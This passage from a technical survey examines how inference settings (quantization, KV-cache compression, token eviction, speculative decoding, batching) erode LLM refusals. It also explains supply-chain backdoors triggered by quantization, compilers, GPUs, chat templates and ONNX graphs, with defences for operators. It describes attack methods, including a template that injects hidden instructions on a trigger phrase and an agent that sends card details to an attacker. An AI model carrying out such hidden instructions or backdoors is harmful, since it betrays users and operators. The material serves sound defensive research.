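Someone who controls the inference engine can silence an expert without changing the stored weights, by preventing the router from choosing it. The router then uses the expert with the next-highest score instead. If a model's refusals depend heavily on a few experts, silencing them could weaken refusals while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact.

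Tests of this idea compare the refusal rate when all experts are available with the rate when selected experts are disabled. As with weight edits, a convincing test also rules out general damage, by checking that the model can still do ordinary tasks and by disabling the same number of randomly chosen experts for comparison.

A mixture-of-experts design doesn't by itself make a model unsafe. In SafeRBench, the Qwen3 model with the best overall safety score uses this design, and so does the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that became riskier with reasoning. Silencing experts requires control of the engine, so the people who can do it are mainly malicious operators, who have easier options, and suppliers who provide a modified engine.

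## Do settings chosen for speed or memory weaken safety?

Some settings chosen for speed or memory weaken safety. Quantizing weights or cached values can remove many of a model's refusals while barely changing its scores on ordinary tests, though the effect varies greatly between models and formats. Exact speculative decoding preserves refusals, but faster approximate versions don't, and batching rarely changes refusals. An operator who makes one of these changes to save money has to retest refusals, because fluency and accuracy don't reliably show whether a model still refuses.

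### Weight quantization

Software typically converts a model to 4 bits by dividing its weights into small groups, such as 64 weights each, and rounding every weight in a group to the nearest of 16 values. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the values are 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2, an error of −0.03. Together, billions of these errors slightly change every logit.

Most answers on an ordinary test survive such changes because the right token scores well above the alternatives. The margin can be smaller for a refusal. If a jailbreak leaves the first refusal token scoring only 0.1 above a compliant one, a small error can reverse their order. An error along the refusal direction can also do more damage than its size suggests.

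*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The formats included several versions of GGUF, the file format llama.cpp uses, and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to decide how to round. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate on any model, with refusals labelled by a judge model.

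| Format | Nominal bits per weight | Largest change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 |

In nine combinations, refusals fell by at least 10 points while the quality score stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. Seven of these were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ conversions. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, refusals fell by 68.2 points while the quality score, which measures similarity to reference text, rose by 8.5 points. The refusal figure comes from the study's main refusal measure, which gave larger falls than the judge did. Quantization is unlikely to have improved the model, so the score may be a poor measure of quality, but an operator who relied on it would have approved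 the conversion.

These results do not show whether the particular rounding errors change refusals or whether any disturbance of the same size would. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. 4-bit quantization increased harmful compliance in one model, reduced it in another, and did not significantly change the third. Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%, when the first eight tokens of a compliant reply were prefilled. Llama 3.2 3B, with no prefill, complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

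Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random ones of the same size. Across six random versions, the average change was close to zero for both models. Reversing the sign of the real errors appeared to reverse the effect, and doubling them made it larger. At half their real size, the errors barely affected how well Llama predicted ordinary text but still lowered its rate of compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points.

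The effect on refusals therefore depends on the exact errors a conversion introduces, which differ from one conversion to the next. This may explain why published results conflict. Kadadekar's GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests about 21 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ version of the same model complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. Differences in prompts and judges may also have contributed, but an operator still can't safely rely on a test of someone else's conversion, even when the method and bit width match.

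The two studies agree that 8-bit weights and the Q4_K_M format changed refusals little. That doesn't guarantee safety, since Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M conversions after further safety checks. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows.

Some developers now test how quantization affects safety. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model refused 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% at 8 bits and 88.5% at 4 bits, with no loss of helpfulness on harmless ones. These figures are reassuring, but they combine every category of harm, so a rise in refusals in one category could mask a fall in another. They also don't cover conversions made by third parties, who may be careless or, in the worst case, may have planted behaviour that appears only after quantization.

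### Quantizing the KV cache

For each new token, a model compares a query vector with the cached keys of earlier tokens and uses the result to weight their cached values:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. Rounding the keys changes how much attention the model pays to each earlier token, including the words that make a request harmful.

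The simplest scheme uses one step size for a whole layer, and the channel (position in the key) with the widest range determines that step. If the widest range is 30, 4 bits give steps of 2, and a channel with a range of 6 has only three or four values left. With its own step size of 0.4, that channel's squared rounding error would fall by 96%. In general, separate step sizes reduce the error in a set of channels by

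1 − (average of R_c²) / R²,

where R is the widest range in the layer and R_c is the range of each channel in the set.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) argue in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that refusals often depend on a few channels with narrow ranges. Operators usually check a compressed model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Perplexity reflects all the channels together, so it can look normal even if the channels behind refusals have lost most of their information.

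Xu and colleagues tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and measured the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, the share was 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, 15.2% for Mistral 7B and 90.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits, so an operator can't assume that cutting one more bit will do as little harm as the previous cut.

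Mistral's loss was smaller than Qwen's but is more worrying, because Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3%. Few operators would deploy Qwen at 6 bits, where its perplexity was already 1,803 times its normal level and its score on a test of simple instructions had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%.

Operators might well use an 8-bit cache, and Qwen also lost refusals with one. vLLM offers two 8-bit formats called FP8, which use some of their bits to cover a wide range of values, leaving fewer for precision. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with the less precise format and 7.1% with the more precise one, compared with 0.2% in a simulation that used evenly spaced 8-bit values. An 8-bit format may therefore be unsafe for a model's cache even if 8-bit weights are safe.

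The right fix depends on the model. With Qwen's cache at 4 bits, keeping the first two layers' portion at 16 bits cut the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Giving every group of 64 channels its own step size barely helped Qwen, but cut Gemma's loss at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. The researchers' procedure for choosing between fixes takes about 35 minutes on a GPU and requires no retraining.

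### Dropping tokens from the cache

Token eviction saves memory by deleting the cached keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant, usually because they have attracted little attention. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) tested one such method, FastKV, on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping a quarter of the tokens. The jailbreaks came from AdvPrompter, which trains one model to write them for another. FastKV raised the attack success rate from 44.0% to 50.6% when Llama itself wrote the jailbreaks, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when a Mistral model wrote them.

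Ni and Lao propose that a jailbreak's elaborate wording draws attention away from the harmful words, which the engine then deletes, leaving the model with too little evidence to refuse. They also describe an opposite failure, in which the engine keeps generic harmful-sounding words but loses the details, and the model responds with stock safety advice unrelated to the question. Only the first failure would make attacks more successful.

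Ni and Lao's explanation is hard to reconcile with their remedy, which finds a direction in the keys that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and makes the engine delete tokens along that direction sooner. If missing evidence causes the harm, deleting more of it should increase the harm. The remedy better fits the reasoning behind an earlier defence, RobustKV, which deletes low-attention tokens so that the model no longer has access to the request. They report that their method improves safety, but that too strong a penalty removes so much of the prompt that the benefit reverses.

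### How the choice of judge changes the result

Another eviction study found a large drop in refusals or none at all, depending on how it counted them. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, sent harmful requests to small models after about 2,000 tokens of neutral filler. The models answered each request twice, once with the full cache and once with only the first four tokens and the last 30%. The researchers scored every reply both with a list of refusal phrases and with a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers. The table shows the refusal rate before and after eviction.

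| Test | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.0% → 80.5% | 99.0% → 99.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit weights | 96.0% → 39.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, official HarmBench requests | 91.0% → 86.5% | 97.0% → 92.5% |

On the first test, a second judge model also found almost no change. A person read the 56 replies on which the phrase list and the classifier disagreed, and sided with the classifier on 53. Most were soft refusals, in which the model declined to help without using any listed phrase. Eviction had mostly changed the way Qwen worded its refusals rather than how often it refused.

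A judge's mistakes cancel out of a before-and-after comparison only if they are equally common both times. Suppose a share h of replies is really harmful, and a judge catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. It will report a harmful rate of

t × h + f × (1 − h).

If no replies are harmful, but compression changes their wording so that f, the share of harmless replies wrongly counted as harmful, rises from 2% to 19.5%, the reported rate of harmful replies rises by 17.5 points. This is roughly what happened with the phrase list on Qwen.

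Removing the filler eliminated the gap between the two measures, and so did using SnapKV, an eviction method that keeps the tokens attracting the most attention. On the official HarmBench requests, both measures fell by 4.5 points, which suggests some of the loss there was real.

Phrase lists can be even more misleading when an attack changes the form of the reply. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching gave an average attack success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model using the StrongREJECT rules gave 2.7%. Those rules score a reply from 0 to 1 as

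(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. Of the 50 replies from the Vicuna model that the researchers read, 31 simply translated the request back into English. This contains no refusal phrase, but it isn't help either.

Learned judges make mistakes too, in both directions:

- **Too many harmful replies.** Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that 4-bit quantization raised Qwen3 1.7B's judged compliance with unsafe requests from 56.7% to 77.6%. But the share of repetitive, incoherent replies rose from 3.1% to 42%, so much of the apparent harm may have been gibberish. Qwen3 4B stayed coherent, and its compliance rose only from 14.7% to 19.0%.
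- **Too few.** Kaya's judge model found harm in 21.1% of Qwen2.5 3B's prefilled replies, while Kaya's own labels implied 38.3%. Many replies hit a length limit just as the model began to comply. By the human labels, 4-bit quantization raised the harmful rate by 19.4 points instead of 6.2, though with a wide margin of error, from 6.0 to 33.4.

The large losses from AWQ, GPTQ and low-bit caches are probably real. Kadadekar had a second judge model relabel 11,470 replies, and none of the dangerous combinations changed category. Xu and colleagues found that their judge agreed closely with people. The exact sizes of the losses are less certain. For one 4-bit version of Mistral 7B, Kadadekar's phrase matching and judge model gave refusal rates that differed by 65 points. An operator comparing a model before and after compression should use a learned judge, count incoherent replies separately, and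 read some of the replies on which scoring methods disagree.

A changed answer to one prompt doesn't show that compression has made a model less safe, even if the judge labels every answer correctly. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit quantization changed the label on 3% to 10% of prefilled requests, but about as many changed in each direction, so the overall rate stayed the same.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding saves time because the large model can check several of the draft model's tokens at once much faster than it can write them one by one. Let p(x) be the draft model's probability for token x and q(x) the large model's. In the exact version, the engine accepts a proposed token with probability

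min(1, q(x) / p(x)).

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the distribution

max(0, q(x) − p(x)) / Σ_u max(0, q(u) − p(u)).

This gives each token exactly the probability it has under the large model. The chance that the draft proposes x and the engine accepts it is p(x) × min(1, q(x)/p(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The overall chance of a rejection is 1 − Σ_u min(p(u), q(u)), which equals the denominator in the replacement rule. The two cancel, so replacements add max(0, q(x) − p(x)), and the total is

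min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, q(x) − p(x)) = q(x).

In the earlier two-token example, the large model gives the compliant token a 1.8% chance. If a less cautious draft model proposes that token 40% of the time, the engine accepts only 4.5% of those proposals and replaces the rest with the refusal token. The compliant token's overall chance is therefore still 1.8% (4.5% of 40%).

Lossy variants of speculative decoding run faster by accepting more of the draft's tokens. One of them adds a constant to the acceptance probability. With a constant of 0.2, the engine in this example accepts the compliant proposal 24.5% of the time, so the chance of complying rises from 1.8% to 9.8%.

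In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six lossy methods with draft models of about 1 billion parameters or less. They reported how much of the gap between the draft and large models' scores each method preserved. The table converts their averages across many acceptance settings into ordinary success rates.

| Measure | Qwen3 8B alone | Qwen3 8B with lossy decoding | Llama 3.1 8B alone | Llama 3.1 8B with lossy decoding |
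|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 10.5% | 26% | 8.5% | 34% |
| Prompt injections that succeed | 18% | 42% | 17% | 36% |
| Coding problems solved | 85% | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Maths problems solved | 93% | 90% | 82% | 79% |

For several methods, coding and maths scores stayed close to normal until the engine accepted about 70% of the proposed tokens, but resistance to attacks often began to fall at about 30%. An operator who loosened the acceptance rule until maths scores dropped would go well past the point where safety began to suffer.

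The researchers explain this with a bound on how far a lossy method can change the average score on a test:

change ≤ Σ_t D_t × I_t.

D_t is the greatest distance between the lossy and exact token distributions at position t, and I_t is the most that the choice of token at that position can change the final score. For attacks, both are largest in the first few tokens, where the reply starts to refuse or comply. In a maths problem, a mistake at almost any step can make the answer wrong, so I_t is spread more evenly across positions.

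The remedy is to use the exact rule for the first few tokens and the lossy rule after that. Using the exact rule for just the first token was enough to restore Qwen3's resistance to jailbreaks. Llama needed it for the first four tokens, which had almost no effect on speed.

These results may exaggerate the danger for two reasons. First, the draft models were very unsafe, with jailbreaks succeeding on them 80% to 90% of the time, so a safer draft would probably do less harm. Second, the measurements are noisy. Exact decoding should match the large model, but jailbreaks succeeded about 16% of the time on Llama with exact decoding, compared with 8.5% on Llama alone. Small rounding differences and a test of only 200 prompts could explain the gap.

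Exact speculative decoding preserves the behaviour of the large model as the operator has configured it, including any damage from other settings. When Xu and colleagues used Qwen2.5 7B with a 4-bit cache as the large model, its refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero. The acceptance rate and speed still looked ordinary, so monitoring them would not have revealed the problem.

### Batching

Batching can change a reply because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPU software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. This shifts the logits very slightly, which is enough to change the top token when two are almost tied.

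*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared replies to the same prompts under different batch conditions at a temperature of 0. In the first of four experiments, on three small models, automated scoring found that 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of labels on ordinary tests changed. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be genuine, lowering the estimated rate to about 0.16%. A second experiment, on 15 models, found no general tendency for safety labels to change more than others, with 159 replies changing from complying to refusing and 81 from refusing to complying.

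The third experiment tested whether safety depends on which other requests share the batch. It found no overall effect, though it could detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more. However, 28 of the 31 changes it recorded were from refusing to complying.

This null result makes a large average effect unlikely for the small models and the version of vLLM that Kadadekar tested, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The experiment would probably have missed a 1 percentage point increase in the rate of harmful answers from sharing a batch, which would mean 10,000 more harmful answers per million harmful requests. A small average effect also doesn't rule out a larger effect on prompts that a model barely refuses, which an attacker could look for.

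The limit of 4.7 points may also be too optimistic. Kadadekar could confirm for only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch. If none of the others did, the experiment would have missed an effect of up to about 21 points on shared batches, because 22.1% of 21 is roughly 4.7.

The 28 unsafe changes justify further study but aren't good evidence of a hazard. Automated scoring identified all 31 changes, and in the first experiment human review confirmed only 27% of such changes. At that rate, about eight of the 31 would be genuine. The 15-model experiment also found more changes towards refusing, so the direction of change may depend on the model.

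In the last experiment, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had appeared to change with the batch. The labels changed on 22 prompts in standard vLLM and on none in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which keeps the calculations the same whatever the batch size. An operator who needs consistent refusals can turn this mode on, but Kadadekar advises testing quantization first because it had much larger effects on the same models.

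## Can a model pass inspection and turn harmful only when deployed?

Researchers have built models that behave well in the configuration an operator tests but badly in the one the operator runs, and a malicious supplier can publish such a model. Quantization is the best-studied trigger, but researchers have also used compilers and differences between GPUs. The easiest method is to leave the weights alone and hide instructions in the chat template.

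Operators have ordinary reasons to run a model in a different configuration from the one that was tested. They may rely on a developer's test results for 16-bit weights, then load the model in 4 bits, compile it for speed and move it from a small development machine to a larger server. A malicious supplier looks for weights that make the model harmless in the tested configuration and harmful in the deployed one. The supplier doesn't need access to the operator's machine, because the operator makes the change that activates the backdoor.

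### How rounding can hide a backdoor

Quantization works as a trigger because many full-precision weights round to the same low-precision value. If the low-precision values are a distance s apart, every weight between ŵ − s/2 and ŵ + s/2 rounds to the value ŵ. A supplier can move a weight anywhere within that interval, changing the full-precision model without changing the quantized one.

Suppose a model makes a harmful tool call whenever three of its weights add up to more than zero, and quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1.

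| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Sum | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's malicious draft | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.10 | Harmful |
| Published model | 0.16 | 0.26 | −0.44 | −0.02 | Harmless |
| Published model after rounding | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | Harmful |

In a real attack, the supplier first trains the model to misbehave and works out the interval for each weight. The supplier then trains it again on clean examples, keeping every weight inside its interval. This second training removes the bad behaviour at full precision, but rounding the weights brings it back.

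Egashira and colleagues first demonstrated this on language models in 2024, after earlier work on other kinds of neural network. In 2025 they extended it to GGUF files.

### Does the backdoor survive a different quantizer?

A supplier who publishes a model openly usually can't know which quantizer each operator will choose. To test how much this matters, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, 2026) trained two translation models of about 1.2 billion parameters, NLLB and M2M100, to swap the words for friend and enemy when translating military messages from English to Ukrainian.

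At full precision, neither model swapped any of the test terms. After 8-bit quantization, NLLB swapped 56% and M2M100 83%. With NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, they swapped 82% and 85% respectively. Quantization also lowered the models' translation scores by 2 to 6 points out of 100, which an operator could easily take for the usual loss in quality from compression. The messages came from templates with a small vocabulary, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made the swap easier to learn.

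They then built the backdoor for INT8, an 8-bit format, and ran the models in three 4-bit formats as well. The table shows the share of terms swapped.

| Model | INT8 | NF4 | FP4 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| M2M100 | 86.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

The position of each format's rounding boundaries matters more to whether the backdoor survives than the number of bits, since NF4, FP4 and INT4 all use four. NLLB's INT8 figure was also much higher here than the 56% in the first experiment, so two builds of the same attack can produce quite different results.

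The effect transferred even less well between quantizers in two language models with 1 billion parameters each, which the researchers had built to write more right-wing political summaries once quantized. With the intended quantizer, the summaries shifted to the right by 0.22 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version built for INT8 lost its right-wing lean completely when quantized with NF4 instead.

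Despite these results, switching quantizers may not be a reliable defence, because a supplier can plan for it. A variant of the translation attack raised NLLB's rate under NF4 from 46.3% to 71.8%, though it barely helped on M2M100. A supplier can also target several formats at once. If one format rounds everything from 0.15 to 0.25 to a single value and another does the same from 0.18 to 0.31, a weight can move between 0.18 and 0.25 without changing its rounded value in either format.

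*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) did this for INT8, NF4 and FP4 together, on six tool-calling models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoor activates only when the model is quantized and the input contains a trigger phrase. The model then calls a tool the attacker has chosen, alters the details of a call or inserts an advertisement.

At full precision, the models did none of this, even on inputs containing the trigger. After quantization, the attack succeeded 76% to 100% of the time, and performance on ordinary tasks stayed close to normal. Those rates are for whichever of the three formats the attack worked best on in each test, so the rate for an operator's format might be lower. The supplier also has to guess the name of a tool that the operator's agent can call. In a demonstration, Liu and Yan served one 9-billion-parameter model from identical files at 16 bits and at 4 bits. The model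 behaved normally at 16 bits but called the attacker's tool on every attempt at 4 bits.

The supplier may not need to provide the base weights. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a related attack in which the supplier publishes only an adapter and doesn't know how the operator will quantize the model. The operator's copy of the base weights would match the developer's exactly.

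### Compilers as triggers

A compiler speeds up a model by merging operations and reordering sums. Adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding slightly, as happens with batching. These changes are far smaller than those from quantization, so a supplier has to amplify them before they can act as a trigger.

In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, first posted in May 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2027) build a backdoor that works only in the compiled model. They edit part of one layer so that certain internal values fall on opposite sides of zero in the compiled and uncompiled models. They then train the later layers to give the attacker's answer only when the values fall on the compiled model's side. The backdoor also needs a trigger token in the request.

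The researchers tested seven models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks, such as deciding on medical treatment, that each had two possible answers. The attack succeeded 85.1% of the time on average with Inductor, the compiler in the PyTorch library. It succeeded 61.7% of the time with CUDA Graphs, which replays a recorded sequence of GPU operations, and 95.4% with 8-bit quantization. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed near 100%.

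The backdoor stayed fairly well hidden in testing. Without compilation, the models built for Inductor gave the harmless answer to about 89% of inputs that contained the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would also rarely include it in an input.

The success rates alone overstate how selective the attack is. The compiled Llama 3.2 1B gave the attacker's answer to every medical question containing the trigger, even without a backdoor. The difference between compiled and uncompiled behaviour is more informative, and it was sometimes small. On the medical task, the backdoored Qwen3-8B gave the attacker's answer 70% of the time when compiled, but gave the harmless answer only 55% of the time when uncompiled.

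Changing the configuration weakened the backdoor but did not reliably remove it. Moving the Inductor models to vLLM lowered the attack's average success rate to 55.3%, with wide variation between models. Changing the compiler mode or the prompt template on Qwen3-8B left the rate between 69% and 83%. At higher numerical precision, the attack still succeeded 77% of the time, but the uncompiled models gave the harmless answer to only 23% of triggered inputs, so the backdoor was mostly no longer hidden before compilation.

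### GPUs as triggers

GPUs of different designs also add numbers in different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a calculation that should equal 1 but came to 0.99999994 on Nvidia's A100 GPU and 0.99999905 on its H100.

One attack changes an image classifier until it gives two labels nearly equal scores for one chosen image. It then searches for small changes to the weights that make two GPUs choose different labels. The image contains no trigger. A tester using one GPU sees the right label, but the same model and image produce the wrong label on the other.

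The researchers tried this on three classifiers and five Nvidia GPU set-ups. At 32-bit precision, the average success rate for each set-up was at least 94%, except when the ResNet-18 classifier ran on an ordinary A100 or an A100 divided into virtual GPUs. Those two set-ups gave identical results, so no backdoor could target only one of them. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

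Several changes disrupted the attack:

- Larger batches left the backdoor almost intact in some set-ups and removed it in others.
- Mixed precision, which does some calculations in fewer bits, cut the success rate to between 10% and 25%.
- One step of further training on clean images cut it to 6% or less.

None of the targets was a language model. To attack one, the supplier would have to know the exact prompt in advance, and the constantly changing batches on a busy server would disturb the rounding further. This is probably the least practical of these attacks on a language-model server.

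### When conversion breaks a backdoor

Changing a model's format can also disable a backdoor. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, by changing about 0.0002% of its parameters. This took under six minutes. A trigger token made the model write a chosen marker word, but the backdoor didn't change the model's most likely next token on any of eight ordinary prompts.

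Tanveer then rounded the weights of several altered models. Three of them had produced their exact target text before rounding. None of those three did so after rounding to 8 bits, and no model did after rounding to 4 bits. A tester who had found the trigger could therefore have exposed these backdoors at full precision, while rounding tended to break them.

The triggers also worked differently when Tanveer exported models to GGUF and ran them in another engine. But the tokenization and chat template changed at the same time, so the November study doesn't show that a file format or an engine can activate a backdoor by itself.

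### Hidden instructions in the chat template

Most chat templates use Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and the engine runs the template on every request. If T is the original template, m the conversation and p a hidden instruction, a malicious supplier can replace T with

T′(m) = p followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase; T(m) otherwise.

When the phrase is present, the template puts the hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, the model receives exactly the text that the original template would have produced. The supplier can choose a phrase that ordinary users are likely to type, so the attack works without the supplier contacting the server. Engines can stop a template from running harmful code on the machine, but that doesn't prevent this attack, because the template only adds text.

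*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, first posted in February 2026) tested this on 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one test, the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions was about 90% with the original template. It changed little when only the template was altered or only the trigger was added, but fell to 15% with both.

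In another test, the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models included it in 90% of replies when the address was visible, 81% when hidden in a comment and 67% when encoded. They never included it without both the altered template and the trigger.

The choice of inference engine made little difference. The researchers repeated the tests on three models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and success rates stayed within 5% of the llama.cpp results on average. All four engines run the template before the model receives any input.

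On a standard set of agent tasks, the trigger made gpt-oss-20b carry out the attacker's task 69% of the time, Mistral 8B 61% and Qwen3-8B 19%. Without the trigger, no model did so more than 0.8% of the time. Qwen3-8B often focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning, so its lower rate may not reflect better safety.

Fogel and colleagues also gave an altered model to a shopping agent. In all four runs that reached the checkout page, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. Defences against prompt injection did little in the benchmark tests, because they check messages and documents for hostile text but don't check the template. One defence cut Mistral's hijacking rate from 83% to 36%, but it left the agent unable to complete any ordinary tasks.

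Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and later removed them. They document one completed security scan, which raised no flags. The site's scanners look for malware and unsafe file formats and treat a template as harmless configuration. Before publishing, the researchers told Hugging Face and LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, about their findings. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

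Many operators are probably exposed to this kind of tampering. Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, and third parties make many of them.

### Backdoors that cross between users

Some model file formats, including the common ONNX format, store a graph of operations for the engine to carry out as well as the weights. A supplier can alter that graph so that data flows between users whose requests share a batch.

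In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) added a few operations to a model's computation graph to detect a trigger at the start of a prompt. An attacker who sends the trigger can receive the reply meant for another user in the same batch, or replace it with one they choose. Both attacks always work once the trigger is detected, because the altered graph copies data from one place in the batch to another.

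A third version changes the model's internal activations for the other user's request, as a steering vector does. The researchers tested it at several layers in each of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With the best layer, it made the model repeat the other user's prompt 88% to 100% of the time, and it could make the model refuse almost every request. The attacker can't choose a victim, though, because the server decides which requests share a batch.

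This attack works only if the operator runs the supplier's version of the calculations. An engine with its own code for a model family uses only the supplier's weights and ignores any altered graph. The risk remains if the operator loads an ONNX file or lets the engine run code that came with the model.

Küchler and colleagues also wrote a checker that traces which users' inputs can affect each output, and ran it on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face. It proved that 361 kept users separate at the input sizes tested, and found that 269 did not. The leaks came from a standard quantization operation that sets its scale from the whole batch, so they were accidental and probably hard to exploit. The checker reached neither result for the other files. It needs fixed input sizes and doesn't support every ONNX operation.

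### Has anyone used these attacks?

Researchers built the backdoors in these studies themselves, and none of the studies documents a criminal or a government using one. This is only weak evidence that no one has, because most of the researchers weren't looking for real cases and a dormant backdoor gives operators little reason to investigate.

The evidence is stronger for template attacks than for attacks that use quantization or compilers. The quantization and compiler experiments used models of up to 9 billion parameters, often on narrow tasks, so it isn't clear how well the attacks would work on a model as large as GLM-5.3-Flash. These attacks also take considerable skill and computing power. Altering a template takes a few lines of text and no training, and it worked on models of up to 72 billion parameters. An operator with limited time should check the template first.

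### What an operator can check

The best defence depends on which supplier is dishonest. If the original developer is honest, the operator can keep out anything a third party might have added by downloading the developer's own weights and template and converting the weights with a trusted tool. According to *SilentCall* (2026), whoever makes a quantized copy has as much opportunity to plant a backdoor as the original publisher, and many people run these copies.

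Converting the weights doesn't protect an operator from a dishonest publisher, because a quantization trigger is designed to activate when an honest operator downloads the full-precision model and compresses it.

An operator can extract the template from a downloaded file and compare it line by line with the developer's original. Fogel and colleagues published a tool for this. They consider the comparison impractical for a whole platform because many organisations change their templates for good reasons, but someone checking a single model can read every difference. They also suggest scanning for templates that add a system instruction when the user's message contains a particular phrase. Such a scan would have caught the altered files they examined, but an attacker can disguise the code to evade it. An operator can avoid this problem by replacing the supplied template with the developer's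 own.

A digital signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. As Tanveer points out, knowing where a model came from doesn't tell you whether it behaves well, and a malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model. A developer's signature on the original weights doesn't cover a GGUF file that someone else made from them. Fogel and colleagues found that these files circulate with no signatures or records of how they were built. A signed record of the source weights, conversion tool and settings would let others repeat the conversion and compare the results.

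Operators should test the exact file they will deploy, with the same quantizer, compiler settings, template and type of GPU. They should also check how the file stores its weights rather than rely on its name, since one of Tanveer's exports had 8-bit rounding in its name but stored its weights in 16 and 32 bits. Comparing replies from the full-precision and deployed versions can also help, although ordinary quantization changes some replies too.

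This works well when quantization is the only trigger and the tester covers the right subject. If a translation model independently swaps each military term 56% of the time, a test with five such terms would show no swaps only 1.6% of the time.

Testing works much less well when the backdoor also needs a phrase in the input. If that phrase appears in one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts has only a 9.5% chance of including it. *SilentCall* recommends varying the context, tools and temperature, with closer testing wherever the model's behaviour starts to change. This improves the odds of finding an arbitrary phrase but can't guarantee it.

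Scanners that look for the trigger directly aren't yet dependable. Tanveer's scanner identified four of five backdoored models, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". An operator can investigate a model that the scanner identifies as backdoored, but can't use the scanner to rule out a backdoor.

An operator who can't find a backdoor may still be able to remove it with further training. Training the later layers on a small set of trusted examples cut the average success rate of Wang and colleagues' compiler attack from 85.0% to 0.6%. Researchers are also developing repairs, such as *ReQOR* (2026), specifically for backdoors triggered by quantization. But even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the operator would have to retest them. Retraining the weights also doesn't remove a hidden instruction in the template.

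## What can one user of a shared server learn about or do to another?

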